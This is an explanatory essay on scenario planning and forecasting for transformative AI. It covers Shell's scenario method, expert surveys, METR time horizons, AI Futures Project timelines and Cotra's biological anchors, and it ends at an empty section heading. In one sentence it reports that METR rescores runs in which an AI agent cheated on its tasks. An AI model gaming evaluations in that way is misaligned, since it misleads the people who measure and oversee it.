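# Why Scenario Planning for the Transition to Transformative AI Is Hard

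## What is scenario planning, and what should it do for the transition to transformative AI?

In scenario planning, an organisation writes several accounts of how the future could unfold and asks how its plans would fare in each. American defence analysts developed the method in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. The oil company Shell brought it into business around 1970, and organisations now use it for subjects as different as climate risk and human spaceflight. In recent years, researchers and policy institutes have applied it to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Schools, power stations and treaties take years to put in place, so people have to make many decisions about the transition before they know how it will go.

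### Scenario, forecast, plan and strategy

A public college that trains bookkeepers might have to decide whether to put up a new building for them, which would take thirty years to pay off, while accounting software is improving. A forecast states how probable an event is or when to expect it, such as "there is a 60 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system will close a small firm's monthly accounts without human correction." A scenario describes coherently how the future could unfold, and is presented as possible but not necessarily likely. In one scenario for the college, the software reaches that standard in 2029 but the tax authority still requires a qualified person's signature, so firms hire fewer bookkeepers and pay more for those who can check a machine's work.

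A plan is a set of intended actions with dates and a budget. For example, the college might plan to construct a building, open it in 2029, and admit 200 students a year. Strategy is the broader choice of what to do now and what to decide later. The college might rent rooms, teach auditing alongside bookkeeping, and reconsider the building in three years if local firms are still advertising for bookkeepers.

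Scholars of scenario planning often complain that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested this by collecting 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the literature, which they narrowed to 77 usable definitions. The definitions largely agree that a scenario is a plausible and internally consistent narrative about the future of the world outside the organisation's control, and that scenarios come in sets whose members differ in some way that matters. By that standard, the story about the tax authority is only one part of a scenario exercise.

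*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), points out that most forecasting models project past trends using a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Scenario writers can instead let the system itself change. The drawback is that a scenario without a probability provides no number to check afterwards, and practitioners still disagree about whether to attach one.

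### From RAND to Shell

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some preferable to others. The word "scenario" came from film-making, where "screenplay" had replaced it. According to an account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, Kahn liked the word because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting.

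Kahn was a physicist who knew decision theory and its limits. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) presents his scenarios as a response to the standard practice of the time, in which analysts assigned probabilities to outcomes and looked for the best expected result. In a 1967 book with Anthony Wiener, Kahn wrote that scenarios should show how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. For the college, that means asking how firms might stop hiring bookkeepers, and at which steps the tax authority or the college could still change the result.

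Scenario planning at Shell was meant for managers who had investments to decide on. The company's 1965 planning system covered six years and was based on the assumption that business would continue much as before. Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and applied his method to France. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how he chose two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured its national companies. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. These were of little use because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies, and managers had no basis for choosing among them.

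The exercise did teach Wack to separate real uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. His team examined each oil-producing country and concluded that none had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the income from pumping them. Output would therefore fall short of what the industry expected, whatever else happened.

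In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. One family had an oil supply disruption in 1975, and the other set out what would have to be true for business to carry on as usual. The presentations went well, but Wack later found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He changed his aim from writing a document that would look good in hindsight to changing how managers saw the world. According to a history of the Shell team in Harvard Business Review (2013), too, the team's work was never really about prediction. Both accounts deserve some caution. Wack was judging his own work, and he concedes that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced any managers the scenarios had not.

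### Crossing two uncertainties

The procedure Wack tried in France, with more preparation added, has become the common way to build scenarios. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes the version of Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner. The group first names the decision it faces. It lists the outside factors that could affect that decision, along with the forces behind them, and ranks them all by importance and uncertainty. Those that rank high on both are critical uncertainties. The group commonly takes two of these, gives each two contrasting values, and writes and names a story for each of the four combinations. It then tests its options against all four stories. Some groups also pick indicators that would show early which story is coming true.

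The college might choose the software's ability and the tax authority's rule:

| | Tax authority accepts accounts with no human signature | Tax authority requires a human signature |
|---|---|---|
| **AI closes accounts unaided by 2030** | Most bookkeeping jobs go within a few years | Fewer bookkeepers, better paid, who check the software's work |
| **AI still needs correction in 2030** | Some firms trust the software too early and need people to repair their books | Work continues much as before |

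The new building pays for itself in the bottom-right cell and perhaps in the one beside it. Renting rooms costs somewhat more in those two cells but loses far less in the others. The method is appealing mostly because the college can see this without deciding which cell is most likely.

It is also quick. GO-Science's facilitation guide *Scenarios* allots 45 to 60 minutes of a workshop to choosing the axes, after an earlier session on the forces at work. But factors left off the axes tend to be held fixed or overlooked. The college's table, for example, omits wages, rival colleges and AI that teaches bookkeeping. Other methods handle more factors but have their own problems. A neat matrix can also teach managers nothing new if it is built on uncertainties that everyone already had in mind, as happened in Wack's French trial.

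### Capability, deployment and transformation

An AI scenario also has to specify which event it describes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, but sources differ on the threshold. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One compares AI with a typical worker in most professions, and a much stricter one compares it with the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other definitions are based on whether AI can pursue goals independently or automate AI research.

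Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on society, whatever kind of system causes them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that builds AI scenarios, gives examples of transformation without highly capable AGI: narrow systems could end energy scarcity, or a dictatorship could use AI to defeat its rivals and make itself permanent. AGI could also exist without transformation, for example if a company had AGI in its laboratory for some time while life outside went on as before.

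Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows; and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between them can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new power source, so neither case shows how long the gaps will be for AI.

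A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may then both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to economic deployment in one place and to the framing of the question in another, so it is poor evidence of a real delay. But it does show how much a forecast date can change when the event is described differently.

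Two scenarios "of AGI in 2030" can differ in the same way. In one, a laboratory has a system that could do all of a bookkeeper's work but keeps it in-house. In the other, firms everywhere have already laid off their bookkeepers. The college would notice nothing in the first case, but a security ministry might face an emergency, because dangerous capabilities can matter long before they are widely used.

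Published scenarios do not always separate AI capability from adoption. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with workforce readiness (widespread or limited) to produce four futures for 2030. In both exponential futures, AI agents spread quickly through business. The matrix omits a world in which capability advances quickly but adoption lags, which is the first case one would consider based on the history of electricity.

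### Risk and deep uncertainty

Ordinary risk involves known outcomes with known odds. Suppose the new building would earn the college 4 million euros if demand for bookkeepers holds and lose it 6 million if demand collapses. If *p* is the probability that demand holds, the expected gain in millions is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. If the college had a reliable estimate of *p*, as an insurer has for house fires, it could use this calculation to decide. Lempert and colleagues accept that this method is right when its assumptions hold.

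People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, how likely each one is, or which model links actions to outcomes. One adviser tells the college that *p* is 0.8, another says 0.3, and neither can point to earlier cases that would settle it. A third objects that the calculation leaves out a future in which each bookkeeper supervises fifty AI agents and needs a different education altogether. Lempert and colleagues also include disagreement over how to value the outcomes in their definition, and they expect people in a dispute to favour whichever probabilities support the policy they already wanted.

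Wack's managers knew the difference from experience. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. For those decisions they had geological theory, comparable rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk, but the first scenarios gave them no such help. Some things can still be predicted when others are deeply uncertain. The college can count today's ten-year-olds to estimate how many school-leavers its district will have in eight years.

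### What makes a scenario credible

A scenario is credible if a decision-maker has good reason to take it seriously. It must be internally consistent. If AI does the bookkeeping and bookkeepers' wages still double, the scenario must explain why, perhaps with a rule that a human bookkeeper must sign the accounts. It also needs supporting evidence, and its assumptions must be open to challenge. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about their methods or assumptions, so they could have chosen scenarios that made them look good.

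A scenario must be relevant to a decision as well as supported by evidence. A careful scenario about AI in warfare may meet every standard of evidence and still not help the college make its decision. The scenarios in a set must also differ in ways that could change the choice, so four scenarios in which the building fills with students are no more useful than one.

Plausibility appears in most definitions, but it depends on what the audience already believes. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn treats plausibility as a great virtue but warns planners not to confine themselves to the most plausible cases, because history produces events that look implausible even in retrospect. Wack worried that managers would reject a set of scenarios if all of them seemed alien, so he always included one without surprises, although in his experience such futures rarely came to pass. With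 AI, even specialists' sense of what is plausible changes quickly. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year.

Whether a scenario comes true is only one test of its quality. The college's four futures exclude one another, so at least three of them will never happen, however good the work. Shell's planners put the oil disruption in 1975, two years late, but a company deciding whether to order tankers could still use the warning. They also wrote a scenario they thought close to impossible, in which three separate miracles kept oil abundant, to show managers how much they were assuming in their expansion plans. Outcomes still matter, and the planners themselves worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the disruption came five or fifteen years later than they expected. If events fall outside every scenario in a set and catch the organisation unready, the scenarios'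 consistency does little to make up for it.

Three kinds of uncertainty make it hard to write credible scenarios for the AI transition. Technical uncertainty is about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and with how much computing power. Social uncertainty is about how governments, companies and the public will respond. People can read the same signal in opposite ways, like the drivers in Farber and Lakhtakia's example who brake or speed up at a yellow light. Tech-tree uncertainty is about which inventions will arrive, in what order and by what route. For the college, much depends on whether AI learns to audit accounts before or after it learns to keep them.

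## Can forecasts tell planners how capable AI will be, and when?

One axis of the college's table, whether software will close a firm's monthly accounts unaided by 2030, is purely technical. If forecasters could answer such questions reliably, the college could cross out one row and prepare properly for the other. Researchers have polled specialists, run tournaments that reward accuracy, and extrapolated measured trends. Enough of their predictions can now be checked to give some idea of how far to trust the rest.

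### What AI researchers expect

Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 researchers, of whom 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey used two definitions of full human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation.

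Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. The gap was still about 70 years in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the dates 2047 and 2116 in Sarma and colleagues' discussion. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. Question order may partly explain it, because people asked about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may bring more obstacles to mind than thinking about "tasks" in general.

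Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the year or the probability. In a 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), some respondents estimated how likely human-level machine intelligence was within ten years, and others estimated how many years would pass before it was 10 per cent likely. People's answers tend to imply later dates when the question fixes the year, although a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both questions.

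Changes in forecasts between surveys that use the same questions are more informative than any single date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave full automation a 50% chance moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, and the date for high-level machine intelligence also moved earlier. But if forecasts could change that much in a year, respondents did not hold their earlier views very firmly.

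### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody working today will be able to check a prediction for 2116, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, mixes long-range questions with short-range ones. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

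Both groups badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that then occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, only some of the resolved questions concerned AI; the rest covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy. Scores on different AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, so several wrong answers may reflect one mistake about the general pace of progress.

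The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast when AGI would arrive under a demanding definition. To qualify, a system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

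The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent rather than 50. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, which becomes about 20 per cent overall.

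Strictly, panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist. A similar distinction applied in November 2025, when the institute reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description, and the institute changed its wording after readers objected.

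In the eighth wave, panellists also predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that any AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase that panellists expected by the end of the year happened in less than three weeks.

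AI also progressed quickly in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted that August and September, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that carry million-dollar prizes. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that about fourteen months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

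The panel's long-range views have moved in the same direction, but slowly. Panellists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The benchmark behind LEAP's software question comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its "time horizon" expresses ability as the length of task an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

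1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.
2. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.
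4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.

The curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter than *h*, is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

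The early figures below are from a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The GPT-5 figure is from METR's page, and the later figures are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
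| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, then revised this to a little over four months for models since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the horizon grew roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. If that explanation is right, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already use a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies will no longer be able to scale it up so quickly.

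The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

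### Why software results do not settle the rest

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the contractors who time them know no more about the background than a new employee would. They lack the kind of knowledge a bookkeeper gains from ten years with a client, such as which supplier always invoices late. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scored it. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

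One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the result, as with code and mathematics. In November 2026 METR added tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

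In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. Models reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

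Some of that difference comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. The rest of the gap could still close quickly if growth continues, because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Naam replies that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. That is important evidence against a simple extrapolation, but it covers a few months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

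Estimates are much longer for software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing some such projects that would take a person years or decades. Estimates of the horizon for roughly the same period therefore range from minutes to years, depending on the work and the success rate required. A planner has to ask which of these tasks the job in question resembles.

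### When a benchmark fills up

A test stops distinguishing between models once they pass nearly all of it, which developers call saturation. METR's measure has this problem because its fitted curve needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as enough that it passes. If a model fails only a few, the estimate depends heavily on those tasks, and a faulty task or a different statistical choice can change it by hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

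Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR then enlarged the collection, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the newest models already failed relatively few tasks in the larger collection. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to build, because confirming that a task takes a month means paying several experts to do it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they grew.

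Saturation therefore weakens the evidence at the top of the range, where forecasters most need it. Some forecasters now use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score for general ability. The index doesn't depend on one set of tasks, but a point on it means even less to a college than an hour of programming does.

### How quickly forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It also publishes regular forecasts, so readers can see how the same people revise the same estimates. For most of the past year, it forecast when AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026, it focused on a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI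 Researcher", the point at which such a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human research team without AI.

| Update | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
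| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less acceleration of AI research before that point. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate about a year and a half earlier.

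By August the group had three ways to estimate the date: METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give a simple version of the uplift method. They assume that uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. If uplift today is *u*, the wait is *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's median values were *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

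The formula is easy to follow but very sensitive to *u*, which nobody knows well. A METR study found uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought its figures were biased downward. Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated, reported an average of 4. With *d* still at 5, the formula dates the Automated Coder to spring 2030 using the lower figure and autumn 2027 using the higher one. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

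On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

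All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. That range is narrow partly because most of the methods start from the same recent acceleration at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group was surprised by how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it, an estimate the group had revised downward in December.

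Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out other inputs.

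Other informed forecasters were also surprised. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

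### What planners can still learn from forecasts

Forecasters have predicted steady trends better than the dates of particular milestones. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and for models up to March 2025 an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In early 2025, a forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon and applied the seven-month doubling time known then would have predicted a little over three hours fourteen months later. The actual horizon was at least 16 hours, about five times the prediction. Even so, the forecast would have been far more useful to a planner than assuming that AI would not improve.

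Revenue has followed ability fairly closely too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year. Forecasters can also track the growth of computing power. They have had much less success estimating how much AI speeds up its own development, and small errors in that estimate shift the forecast dates of later milestones by years.

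Planners can reasonably expect, then, that over the next year or two AI will keep taking on longer tasks where a computer can check the result, such as matching a ledger to bank statements in bookkeeping. When AI will be able to judge whether a client's explanation for a missing invoice is honest is less clear, so a college could shift its teaching towards that kind of work without first deciding when AGI will arrive. Tournament and panel forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too cautious, so planners should allow for technical progress to come sooner than the published median, but they have no comparable reason to expect earlier adoption.

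Published dates need adjusting before they can be compared. LEAP's experts said 2050 for AGI, which has to be on sale at a limited price. The AI Futures Project says 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could exist inside one company and do only AI research. LEAP also asked its question six months before METR's report, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. Mother Jones describes the people most alarmed about the coming months as a small community whose premises many others dispute.

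The actual date can also fall far from the median. Zvi notes in *AI #194* that even well-calibrated forecasters will see half of all events happen after their median date, so a quiet 2027 would make the November forecasts somewhat less credible without refuting them. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070.

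If the college opens the building in 2029 and takes thirty years to pay it off, LEAP's figures imply roughly even odds that AGI will arrive before the last payment. The college therefore cannot justify the building by assuming that AGI is too far away to matter, but it also has no grounds for assuming that AGI is certain to arrive by 2030.

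## How much computing power does transformative AI require?

Besides asking specialists for a date or extending a trend in test results, forecasters can estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need and then work out when someone will be able to pay for it. They use this method because AI systems have improved largely through training with more computing power. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She anticipated much of the AI boom, but her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was in the 2050s, which most forecasters who use such models now consider far too late.

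### Scaling laws and biological anchors

The approach depends on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources developers put into a model and how well it performs. As computing power, data and model size grow together, a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Developers can extend the curve with some confidence, but it doesn't show at what point a model could run a bookkeeping firm.

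Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked for that point in biology. She measured computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single sum or multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra compared this with six "anchors":

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does while a child grows up.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.
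- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does roughly as much computing per second as a brain, trained by ordinary methods on short, medium or long tasks.

Cotra gave most weight to the neural network anchors, for which she used this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

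*F* is the computation the model does per second of experience. Cotra put it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that developers adjust in training, and she expected about 3 × 10^14 of them. *K* and α come from a scaling law for data, so the part in brackets is the number of practice rounds a model of that size needs. *H*, the "effective horizon", is how many seconds each round lasts before anyone can tell whether the model did well. A bookkeeper who enters the wrong amount may find out within minutes, when the ledger fails to balance, but one who chooses the wrong accounting method may not find out until the end of the year.

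Cotra was most uncertain about *H*. A year has about 30 million seconds, so replacing one-second rounds with one-year rounds raises the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Her median estimates for the neural network anchors therefore ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The distribution combining all six anchors covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

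### From a requirement to a date

Developers close the gap in three ways. They buy cheaper chips, spend more money, and find algorithms that get the same result from less computing. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If that growth is steady, then:

years to wait = log10(required compute / present compute) / orders of magnitude gained per year

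Both amounts in the fraction must assume the same algorithms, because the growth rate already counts later improvements. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the formula gives these dates:

| Required compute, with 2020 algorithms | Gap to close | At 0.6 orders a year (about fourfold growth) | At 1 order a year (tenfold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 8 orders | 2033 | 2028 |
| 10^34 FLOP | 11 orders | 2038 | 2031 |
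| 10^37 FLOP | 14 orders | 2043 | 2034 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of a million, which moves the estimated date by ten years at the slower growth rate and six at the faster one. In the last row, the choice of growth rate alone moves the date by nine years. The growth rate therefore deserves at least as careful study as the anchors.

### What happened to the 2020 forecast

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, attributes most of her error to that part. The article draws on John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind her model and a later one by Tom Davidson with data from the research group Epoch AI. Both models were close on spending and hardware prices, but they projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year,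 and it grew 10.7-fold. These two rates are close to those in the table.

Algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year, compared with the 30 per cent Cotra had assumed. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 per cent a year. She lowered this figure because researchers could work directly towards a narrow benchmark but not towards a transformative system that nobody had built. Later studies found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where many easy improvements remain, than on tasks like matching the 2012 system.

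Critics at the time mostly objected to other parts of the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. No new approach has displaced the existing one so far, although he was probably right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's result followed mostly from an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and only briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms.

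The most useful criticism for planners came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He pointed out that Cotra had used single values for important growth rates when she should have used ranges. This probably helps explain why her model gave transformative AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as today's median forecast. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the arrival date, but the early limit failed.

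Davidson's model originally gave 2043 as the date for AGI, but with Epoch AI's growth rates it gives 2030. The new date matches much current opinion, but that does not confirm the model, because AGI has not arrived and another assumption could be as wrong as the original growth rates. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test such models by varying the main assumptions and comparing predictions with events.

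### Why the requirement keeps moving

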